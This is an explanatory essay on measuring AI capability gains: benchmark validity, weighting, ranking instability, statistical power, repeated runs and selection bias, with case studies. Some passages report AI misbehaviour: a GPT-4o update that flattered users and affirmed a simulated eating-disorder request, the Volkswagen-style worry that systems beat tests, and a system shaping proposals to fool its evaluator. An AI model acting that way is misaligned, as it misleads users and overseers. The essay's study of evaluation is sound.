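# Can AI capability improvements be reliably measured and demonstrated?

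## What it takes to show that one AI system is better than another

An AI evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence system can do. Developers run evaluations to decide whether a new version is ready for release, customers look at the results to choose between products, and governments use them to judge how a system might be misused. Testers usually evaluate language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks or questions (called items) with a scoring rule. They run the same benchmark on several systems to compare them.

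Benchmarking began as a way for DARPA, the American defence agency that funded much of AI research, to tell whether that research was making progress. AI researchers of the 1960s had promised far more than they delivered. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave some students one summer to build a good part of a visual system. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), DARPA settled on a scheme in the late 1980s in which researchers would get public data for one narrow problem, build systems to solve it, and receive a score on data that none of the systems had seen.

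Companies now want benchmarks to show that a new model is better at programming or reasoning, which is a much stronger claim than saying it got ten more questions right. Many people who work on evaluation doubt that anyone can reliably back up such claims, and some expect the problem to get worse.

### A score and the ability behind it

A capability is what a system can do under suitable conditions, as opposed to what it did on one occasion. It can't be measured directly, as height can. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to language models, distinguishing the construct from every measurement of it. A single failed item is an especially poor measurement because the model may have had an unlucky run, the question may have been ambiguous, or the marking program may have misread a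 correct answer. For that reason, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar items.

The score also depends on the harness, the software that supplies the model with prompts, tools and memory and sets the rules for retrying and stopping. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, points out that a test of an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) is always a test of the model and harness together. Scoring requires ground truth, which is the correct verdict on an answer from a source that the testers have reason to trust. If an agent is asked to book a flight, the ground truth comes from the reservation database rather than the agent's report that it made the booking.

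Even if all of that goes well, there is still a gap between the questions in the benchmark and the work that people care about. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of its publication AI 800-3, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the set, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy have an added source of uncertainty, which is that a different selection of questions might have given a different result.

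Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M, together with assumptions A, supports an inference I. People who quote a benchmark score usually state the measurement and the inference but leave out the assumptions, and nearly all arguments about whether AI progress is measurable are about those assumptions.

### From ten extra tasks to a better system

Suppose version A of a system solves 400 of the 500 tasks in a benchmark and version B solves 410, so the scores are 80 and 82 per cent. B solves 30 tasks that A failed, and fails 20 that A solved.

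| | B solves | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| A fails | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 410 | 90 | 500 |

B is better by ten on these tasks in this run. Any broader claim requires six steps, each of which can go wrong in a different way.

1. Choose the tasks. They may not represent the ability that the claim is about.
2. Run both systems. One may get a better harness than the other, or more help in showing its best performance.
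3. Score the answers. The answer key, or whoever applies it, may be wrong.
4. Allow for chance. A second run might shrink the lead or reverse it.
5. Generalise to tasks that nobody tested. The developer may have fitted B to this benchmark in particular, deliberately or not.
6. Generalise to use. Success on test tasks may not help anybody with real work.

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow an image from the measurement theorist Michael Kane, comparing these steps to the spans of a bridge. If one fails, the conclusion can fail even if the others hold. B's lead is so small that a minor error could account for it. If 2 per cent of the answer key is wrong, that is ten wrong entries in 500, enough to explain the whole lead if they all favour B. They probably don't, but nobody can know without checking. Chance is just as much of a concern. The two versions had the same result on 450 tasks, so the case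 for B rests on the other 50, which split 30 to 20. Fifty tosses of a fair coin can easily split that way.

Scoring can go wrong even with a careful answer key. Anthropic describes a test from the benchmark τ2-bench in which its model Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, and the scoring rule marked it as a failure. If B had been the more inventive of our two versions, some of its 20 losses might also be good solutions marked as failures.

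The fifth step, from tested to untested items, has the most explicit theory behind it. Statisticians can justify it if the tested items had no influence on the system, are independent draws from a single population, and are numerous enough. Commercial pressure works against the first condition. In *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, Gal (2024) compares this pressure on evaluations to the case of Volkswagen's diesel cars, which switched to a clean mode in laboratory tests but emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides allowed by American rules on the road. He advises assuming in every evaluation that somebody has a reason to beat the metric.

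An AI system's output can look good without being useful. Lydia Chilton, a computer scientist at Columbia University, gives the example of a cold email that reads just as a good one should but may not get a reply. Her example appears in *How Do You Measure AI?*, a Communications of the ACM article from when GPT-4o was OpenAI's best model.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say AI progress is hard to measure may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

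The mildest criticism is that today's tests are poor and that better practice would fix them. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading conferences, describes the science of evaluating language models as still in its early stages and gives benchmark builders a checklist. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* likewise describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Matthias Bethge of the University of Tübingen told Communications of the ACM that current methods need a significant upgrade, and he proposes replacing fixed tests with a constantly growing pool of items. There is good evidence for this criticism, including faults that the field could correct whenever it chose to. Gal notes that every first-year student of machine learning learns not to train on the test data. A closely related rule is that one shouldn't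 judge a system on the tasks that guided its development. Yet *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that of 90 studies of self-improving AI systems, only 60 per cent reported a test on tasks that had played no part in choosing which changes to keep.

A more pessimistic view is that comparing AI systems gets harder as they become more capable, so better practice only delays the problem. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, build a model in which a test item separates the leading systems only if its difficulty is close to the limit of what they can do, because all of them solve easier items and none solves harder ones. As the systems improve, the useful items become the very hardest, which only scarce and expensive experts can write. Sean Goedecke, in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, reaches a similar conclusion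 from his own use of AI for programming. He says he would lose to a chess engine from the early 1980s. Without an objective measure of chess ability, engines would seem to him to have stopped improving at about that point, although modern ones have double the rating. A person who judges AI models by talking to them should expect the same illusion, in which progress looks fast until the models match the judge's ability and then appears to stop.

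That seems right about impressions, but chess doesn't easily support the conclusion that measurement itself must fail. Chess engines get their ratings by playing games, and even a beginner can see who won. How much harder measurement becomes therefore depends on how much of what people want from AI has an outcome as clear as the result of a chess game.

AI can be the measurer as well as the thing measured, and the two roles should be kept distinct because a flaw in the measurer can look like a change in the thing measured. Testers increasingly use a language model as a judge, to grade or compare the outputs of other models. Such a judge can make mistakes, whereas a verifier, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs, never accepts a wrong result within its domain. The distinction matters most when an AI system takes part in improving itself. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) write in *Recursive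 Self-Improvement in AI* that "better" in this setting always means better according to some evaluator, whose quality limits what the process can achieve.

The strongest claim about this second role is that some improvements are impossible to certify automatically, even in principle. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind. It considers a gate, a program that receives an old version p and a candidate q, always finishes, and either accepts or rejects q. The gate is meant to accept every candidate that improves on p and reject all others. In the paper's toy measure of quality, a program scores 1 if, on the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1, and otherwise it scores 0.

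Let p be a program that stops and outputs 0, so its score is 0. Let q be a program that contains a copy of the gate, runs it on the pair (p, q), and then outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if the gate rejects q. A classical theorem of Stephen Kleene's shows that a program can refer to its own code in this way. A gate that accepts q has therefore let through a program no better than p, and a gate that rejects q has turned away a real improvement. Every possible gate fails on a candidate like this, and Moser and colleagues show that letting the gate toss coins doesn't avoid the problem. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using Rice's theorem, an older result on which properties of programs no algorithm can decide, and credits the application to a 2012 paper by Wiedermann.

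The proof is sound, but it concerns the worst case. Either guarantee is easy to get alone. For example, a gate that rejects everything never accepts a dud. A gate can provide both if it limits how long each program may run and how many candidates it will consider, but the guarantees then apply to the time-limited score rather than the true one. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a human. None of this affects whether version B, with its 410 tasks, is an upgrade, but it would matter for a system that had learned to predict its own evaluator and could shape its proposals accordingly.

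### Why comparing can be easier than measuring

"How good is B?" and "is B better than A?" are different questions, and a test that does badly on the first may do well on the second. Esposito and Zhang's own model shows why. They write the score of a system as

score = true quality + bias + noise,

where bias is any systematic gap between benchmark and reality. Subtract A's score from B's, and whatever bias the two systems share disappears. If the 500 tasks are too easy and flatter both versions by eight points, both scores are wrong and the two-point lead is untouched. What remains is any bias that belongs to one system alone. Suppose B's training data included some of the items and A's did not: the comparison then absorbs the full error.

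For years, image-recognition researchers competed on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when a team later built a new test set using the original method, models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on it but kept their ranking. Other replacement datasets also produced large drops and a stable ranking. ImageNet scores therefore correctly showed which models were better, even though they were a poor measure of accuracy on photographs in general.

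This probably doesn't carry over fully to A and B. Progress on ImageNet came in big steps (reported error fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.57 per cent in 2015), and big gaps are more likely than small ones to persist when the test changes. Freiesleben and Zezulka's other case is less encouraging. In a 2017 contest to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out, 160 teams submitted models, and when researchers redrew the test data at random, the winner for school grades changed more than half the time. A two-point lead is closer to this case than to ImageNet.

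Comparing models directly may also work when their benchmark scores no longer distinguish them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines transcripts, the full records of how each model went about its tasks, from benchmarks on which the leading models all score near the ceiling. The transcripts still contained information about capability, and pairwise judging was the most effective way to extract it. In some domains, this information was in the models' reasoning and tool use, with none in their messages.

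The other reason for optimism is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. Chilton gives computer code as the standard case, since anyone can run a program and see whether it did the right thing. Some benchmarks are designed to use this asymmetry. BrowseComp, for example, asks agents to find obscure facts on the open web that are easy to verify once found, so a tester doesn't need to be as good at searching as the system being tested. This is the best reply to the worry that people can't assess systems more capable than themselves, but it applies only to work that is easy to check, and much work isn't. According to Anthropic's guide, experts may disagree over whether a research report is comprehensive, and the facts it should match keep changing.

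## Choosing what to test, and the losses an average hides

Showing that one AI system is better than another starts with choosing the tasks to test. This is easy for a narrow system such as a chess program, which only has to play chess. But people ask a language model to fix code, translate letters, plan diets and explain blood tests, and they keep inventing new requests. Any test covers a finite sample of these tasks, so two systems can match on every item in it and still differ on the next one.

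*Universal Intelligence* (Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, 2007) illustrates the underlying problem with a number sequence. Asked what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10, on the rule that the k-th number is 2k. But the rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers and then 58. People apply Occam's razor and reject this rule as needlessly complicated. Testers make a similar assumption when they expect a system that did well on 500 tasks to do well on the 501st. That assumption is often reasonable, but adding more items to the test never quite removes the need for it.

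### A test that contains every task

Legg and Hutter tried to define a test with nothing left out. In their framework an agent, which can be any system that acts, takes turns with an environment. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins and the agent earns a dollar for guessing how many land heads. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, which pays off half the time. With biased coins, a good agent will notice and change its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or exam fits this format. The agent's universal intelligence is

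Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E,

where

- π is the agent and Υ(π) is its score;
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can generate and whose total reward never exceeds 1;
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ;
- K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ on some fixed computer, the "reference machine";
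- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

The cap on total reward affects how the test compares agents that earn their rewards at different times. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the totals are 90 and 36, and after 1,000 turns they are 900 and 936, so the winner depends on when the tester stops counting. With the cap, Legg and Hutter don't have to choose a stopping point, because each environment has its own schedule for giving out a limited reward. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight so that agents that apply Occam's razor will do well on average.

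The measure gives every agent a single number, so it can rank any two versions, even when each is better at different tasks. But nobody can compute the number exactly. Finding K(μ) requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general method for determining whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can approach the value, but with no way to determine how close it is.

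The choice of reference machine is just as much of a problem. For any universal computer U and any environment X in which a perfect agent earns the full reward of 1, one can build a machine that generates X when its program is the single bit 0, and runs the rest of the program on U when the first bit is 1. The new machine can run everything that U can, so it is an equally valid reference machine. But X now has a complexity of one bit and a weight of one half, and all other environments together have a weight of at most one half. An agent that is perfect in X and earns nothing anywhere else therefore scores at least as well as one that earns nothing in X and is perfect everywhere else.

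Hutter, who co-invented the measure, raised this kind of objection with Jan Leike in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. For many purposes that change matters little, but the formula for Υ has K in the exponent, so a 100-bit translator can change the weight of a task by a factor of up to 2^100.

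Even a natural choice of machine would not explain why simple tasks should count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler ones more weight. This objection is strong for anyone who wants to compare two products. A hospital takes far more bits to describe than a game of noughts and crosses, so a version that got much better at medicine and slightly worse at noughts and crosses would probably score lower overall.

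### The weights decide the winner

Without weighting the tasks, we can safely call B better than A only if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. This rule is a partial order, which means it can leave some pairs unranked. It doesn't rank A and B, because B has 30 gains but also 20 losses. To rank them, somebody has to decide how many gains make up for a loss.

Suppose the 500 tasks are of three kinds.

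| | Tasks | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 200 | 75% | 85% |
| Law | 200 | 80% | 80% |
| Translation | 100 | 90% | 80% |
| **Average, all tasks equal** | | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| **Average, all three kinds equal** | | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| **Average, translation 60%, the others 20% each** | | 85.0% | 81.0% |

Changing the weights can make B win, draw or lose, even though every answer stays the same. With these scores, B is ahead exactly when programming has more weight than translation, and the weight of law doesn't affect the order.

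Most benchmarks report a plain average. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) say this follows "unspoken utilitarian principles" and warn that it may have created an illusion of progress. The principles do seem unspoken, since programming may count for twice as much as translation only because the benchmark's builders found twice as many programming problems. Every index that combines several benchmarks into one number also involves a choice of how much each part counts.

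### More varied tests, less stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, found that more varied benchmarks produce more fragile rankings, so making a benchmark broader may not reduce the effect of any single choice. They borrow from social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a group decision, and treat models as candidates and tasks as voters. Some benchmarks average the scores, while others use only each task's ranking and order the models by how often they beat a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task.

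Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates can satisfy four modest conditions together. The method should work for any pattern of votes, rank one candidate above another if every voter does, give no single voter the power to decide every result, and order any two candidates based only on how the voters rank those two. Benchmarks that count wins violate the last condition. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks.

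| Number of tasks | Ranking of three models | Ranking after model 4 joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At first, models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each. Adding model 4 puts model 2 ahead by 19 wins to 16 (the paper prints 17, but model 2 leads either way), even though the order of models 1 and 2 doesn't change on any of the nine tasks.

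Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, so Zhang and Hardt measured those too. They replaced some of a task's correct labels with random ones. This preserves the order of the models on that task but shrinks the gaps between them, so the task affects the average less, as if it had been given a lower weight. They then searched for the mixture of noise across tasks that changed the overall ranking most.

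On OpenLLM, a leaderboard with six very different tasks, the search moved at least one of the top 100 models by about 85 places. On SuperGLUE, whose eight tasks rank models in largely the same order, the biggest move was a third of the table's length. Across the benchmarks that average scores, disagreement between task rankings had a correlation of 0.96 with instability when Zhang and Hardt measured instability by the number of model pairs whose order reversed, and 0.77 when they measured it by the biggest move. For benchmarks that count wins, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50.

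These are rather extreme worst cases, since the search could randomise 99 per cent of a task's labels. But with at least half of every task's labels intact, one model on OpenLLM moved about 45 places. A benchmark can be stable because it tests much the same thing many times, but it then covers little of what a general-purpose system does.

Arrow's theorem needs at least three candidates, so it doesn't apply to a developer who compares only B with A, but it does apply to a series of such comparisons. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats metrics rather than tasks as the voters, and compares three older models on questions about formal logic by accuracy, speed and length of output. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and length. If a company switched whenever another model won on two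 of the three metrics, it would go from GPT-3.5 to Qwen1.5 to GPT-4 and back to GPT-3.5, and each switch would count as an improvement. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle among the models in 51 of the 57 subjects they searched.

The problem is less severe than that figure suggests, because a subject counts if even one set of three models forms a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Gordienko and colleagues also checked many smaller sets of models, one subject at a time. With three metrics that were all versions of accuracy, majority comparisons always gave a consistent order. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, they gave one in about 81 per cent of cases. Where no consistent order exists, the paper recommends a shortlist, the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside it. That seems more honest than forcing a ranking,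 though it is less useful to a company that wants to present its new model as its best.

### The tasks that B lost

An average lets a gain on one task offset a loss on another, but that gain doesn't make up for the loss to someone who relied on the lost task. When a new version fails a task that the old one handled, programmers call it a regression. B has 20 regressions. Some may be due to chance, but suppose that all are real and that ten are in translation, where B gained nothing. A translation agency would then have lost a ninth of the tasks that used to work, even though B was announced as two points better.

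In 2023, people argued publicly about whether ChatGPT was getting worse, and many users were convinced it was. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, then one of the two models behind ChatGPT. These are some of the results from the revised paper.

| GPT-4's success rate | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composite numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
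| Questions that need several Wikipedia lookups | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Code that passes its tests as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| The same code with extra text removed | 52.0% | 70.0% |

The overall score on the medical exam fell by about four points, but 12.2 per cent of the answers changed, because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. Randomness alone doesn't seem to explain such changes. On an opinion survey, 27 per cent of the answers from the older model GPT-3.5 differed between March and June, whereas two runs of the same version disagreed on 2.8 per cent of answers in March and 7.0 per cent in June.

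Headline writers asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study showed a change in behaviour but no loss of capability. They wrote that models acquire their capabilities in an expensive first stage of training that developers don't repeat, whereas cheap, frequent fine-tuning changes which capabilities a given prompt brings out.

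They also found that the original test of primes was flawed because all 500 numbers were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version called almost everything prime and the June version called almost everything composite. Both versions were guessing, and the March version scored higher on the original test because its usual guess was "prime".

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own, and the drop from 84 to 51 per cent in the table comes from this larger set. The results probably conflict because the two teams chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, to block shortcuts. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, of which about 95 per cent have such a factor and about half are even. The March version could spot many of these easy ones. Whether GPT-4 appeared to have got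 worse at recognising primes therefore depended on which composites the testers picked.

On programming, the revised figures support the reply. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running, but the code itself was more often correct. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that slightly different prompts would bring back the old capabilities. That may well be true, but users go without those capabilities until somebody finds the prompts. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that software built on the old version might break. A user with such software would get the 10 per cent result on the day of the update and could get the 70 per cent result after repairing it.

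### Losses that got past the tests

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update generally looked good on the company's test sets, which cover mathematics, programming, chat and personality. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

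Users got a sycophantic model that flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and received them.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so sycophancy in effect had zero weight. The A/B test may have been worse than no test, since people tend to like being agreed with. The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that combining them caused the problem. If that is right, testing changes one at a time can't show that the combined update is an improvement.

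OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions and then restored the previous version of the model. It promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some versions early, and to list known limitations when it announces an update.

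The GPT-4o tests missed an aspect of quality that nobody had asked them to cover. In Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the failures were in things that tests usually do cover, such as whether code has valid syntax. In August and early September of that year, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. The cause was three faults in the software and servers that deliver the models to users:

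- A routing error sent some short requests to servers set up for very long documents. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, at the start, and 16 per cent in the worst hour.
- A faulty setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code.
- A bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word.

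Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a trial release to a small group, but they didn't pick up the problems users were describing. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer can still end up correct. Another may be that the routing error affected few requests at the start. Even if all of them had failed, a 500-task benchmark run on the same servers would have lost only about four tasks. The damage was less evenly spread among users, because someone whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. About 30 per cent of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted.

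The complaints were also hard to interpret because the three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It corrected the routing, rolled back the other two changes, and added a check for unexpected characters before deployment. It also developed evaluations that were better at telling a working installation from a broken one, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

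## How large an improvement must be before a test can detect it

Anthropic's evaluations were too noisy to reveal faults that its customers had already noticed. Testers can calculate how noisy a benchmark is, often before running it, and from that the smallest improvement it could reliably detect. For a benchmark like our 500 tasks, that is about four points, twice B's lead.

### Two ways to compare 410 with 400

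Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an imaginary, unlimited pool of similar questions. The standard error of a score is roughly how far the score would typically move if the testers drew a fresh set. If a system solves a share p of the pool, its result on one random task is 1 or 0, with variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, so

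standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of A's score is √(0.80 × 0.20/500), or 1.8 points, and that of B's is 1.7 points. The variances of independent scores add, so the difference has a standard error of √(1.8² + 1.7²), about 2.5 points. Dividing the lead by its standard error gives z = 2/2.5, about 0.8. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen 5 per cent of the time if the systems were equally good.

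A and B attempted the same 500 tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, but the calculation above treats their scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks. A paired test instead compares results task by task, scoring each task +1 if only B solved it, −1 if only A did, and 0 if they had the same result. The average is still 10/500, or two points, but the variance per task falls to 50/500 − 0.02², about 0.1. The standard error falls to √(0.1/500), about 1.4 points, and z rises to about 1.4. Since only the 50 disagreements count, (30 − 20)/√50 is a shortcut that gives about the same z. If each disagreement were equally likely to favor A or B, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five.

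Neither test shows an improvement, but B could still be better, since the paired 95 per cent interval for its lead runs from −0.8 to +4.8 points.

Pairing requires no new tests if the testers have kept the result of every task, and it sometimes detects a difference that the separate intervals leave unclear. *PaperCritic* (2026) trained a small model to judge whether scientific papers are sound and compared it with larger models on 100 papers. The small model scored 45.1 (interval 39.2 to 50.8), and Claude Opus 5 scored 39.1 (interval 34.1 to 44.1). The paired interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 11.8 points, which just excludes zero, even though the two separate intervals overlap.

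### How many tasks would be enough

A test can miss a real improvement, and its power is the probability that it won't. The usual target is 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level. To detect a true gain of δ, testers then need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/δ²

tasks, where v is the variance of the difference on a single task. The 1.96 guards against false alarms and the 0.84 against misses.

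| | v | Tasks needed to detect 2 points | Smallest gain that 500 tasks can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 0.308 | about 6,000 | 6.9 points |
| Paired | 0.0996 | about 1,950 | 4.0 points |

With 500 tasks, even the paired test would detect a true two-point gain only about three times in ten. Because δ is squared, detecting half the gain takes four times as many tasks, so a one-point gain at the same rate of disagreement would need about 7,800. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point gain takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

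Real benchmarks of this size have similar limits. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts and uses a language model to compare answers, gaps in win rate of less than three points are within the noise, according to *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026). Some designers calculate in advance how many items they need. *Music I Care About* (2026), a benchmark of music perception, reports that 300 items were enough to detect a six-point gap. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes publishing the number of tasks a benchmark has divided by the number it needs. For B's lead, that ratio would be 500/1,950, or about 0.26.

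Large improvements are much easier to detect. If a new version were ten points better and disagreed with the old one on a fifth of the tasks, about 150 tasks would be enough to detect the improvement. So a developer who releases five successive upgrades, each worth two points, may be unable to demonstrate any single upgrade on 500 tasks, yet could easily show that the last version beats the original.

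### Running the test again

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a second run of B might not solve the same 410 tasks. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing models, warns that one model run twice can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging over several runs reduces this noise. If each version attempts every task K times, the variance of the difference is

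(ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K)/n,

where ω² measures how much the true gap between the versions varies from task to task, and the two σ² terms measure their run-to-run luck.

If luck accounts for 70 per cent of the variance in our example, ten runs of each version would cut the paired standard error from 1.4 to about 0.86 points. A two-point lead would then reach z = 2.3, though the lead might change with more runs. Even endless runs couldn't get the standard error below 0.77 points, because the 500 tasks would still be only one possible selection.

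The assumption of 70 per cent is plausible. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, run-to-run noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models scoring near 50 per cent must be 11 points apart for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test with one run each. Either pairing or averaging over runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

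Wang also compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that involve fixing real bugs in Python software. Pairing alone gave z = 1.7. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints, the saved versions of a model in training, raised z to 3.5. Achieving the same increase by adding tasks would have required about four times as many tasks in total.

Reporting only the spread between repeated runs leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which matters even for a system with no randomness. On 100 true-or-false questions, a score of 52 isn't reliably better than a score of 50, even if every run gives the same result. Miller advises against trying to reduce the spread between runs by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. A model that gets a question right 60 per cent of the time will then always get it right, and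 one that gets it right 40 per cent of the time will always get it wrong. This removes the variation between runs, but in his example it triples the variance between questions.

### Tasks that come in families

The formulas above also assume that the tasks are independent. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or translate one question into several languages, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. If each source supplies m tasks, and results on two tasks from the same source have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the score grows by a factor of

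1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If each source supplies ten tasks and results on tasks from the same source have a correlation of 0.1, 500 tasks give about as much precision as 263 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, which treats the questions as independent. The ratio was only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, so testers have to check it for each benchmark.

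Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how much the number of sources matters on GSM-Symbolic, which generates school mathematics problems by changing the details in a template. A small model's scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. There, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks chosen at random.

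Statisticians can correct for clusters afterwards by resampling whole sources instead of single tasks, but this requires many sources. When Qiu computed 95 per cent confidence intervals this way, they contained the right value only 53 per cent of the time with two projects and never with one. To avoid this problem, Qiu estimates the correlation from earlier systems' results, which are often public. Results from ten earlier systems predicted the extra noise for a typical new one to within 3 per cent, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects.

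### The best of 27

So far we have assumed that B was the only candidate. In practice, developers try many checkpoints and prompts and report the best, which tends to be a lucky one as well as a good one. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, model each variant's score as its true level plus random errors, some of which the whole family shares. If all k variants are equally good, it follows that the winner's score is too high on average by

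σ × √(1 − ρ) × e_k,

where σ is the standard error of one score, ρ is the correlation between the variants' scores, and e_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. This maximum is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27.

Yang and Chen use the number 27 because Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on a public comparison platform and then released the best. On our 500 tasks, picking the best of 27 equally good variants would add about 2.5 points to the winning score if the variants' scores had a correlation of 0.5, and 1.1 points if it were 0.9, so B's whole lead could come from this selection.

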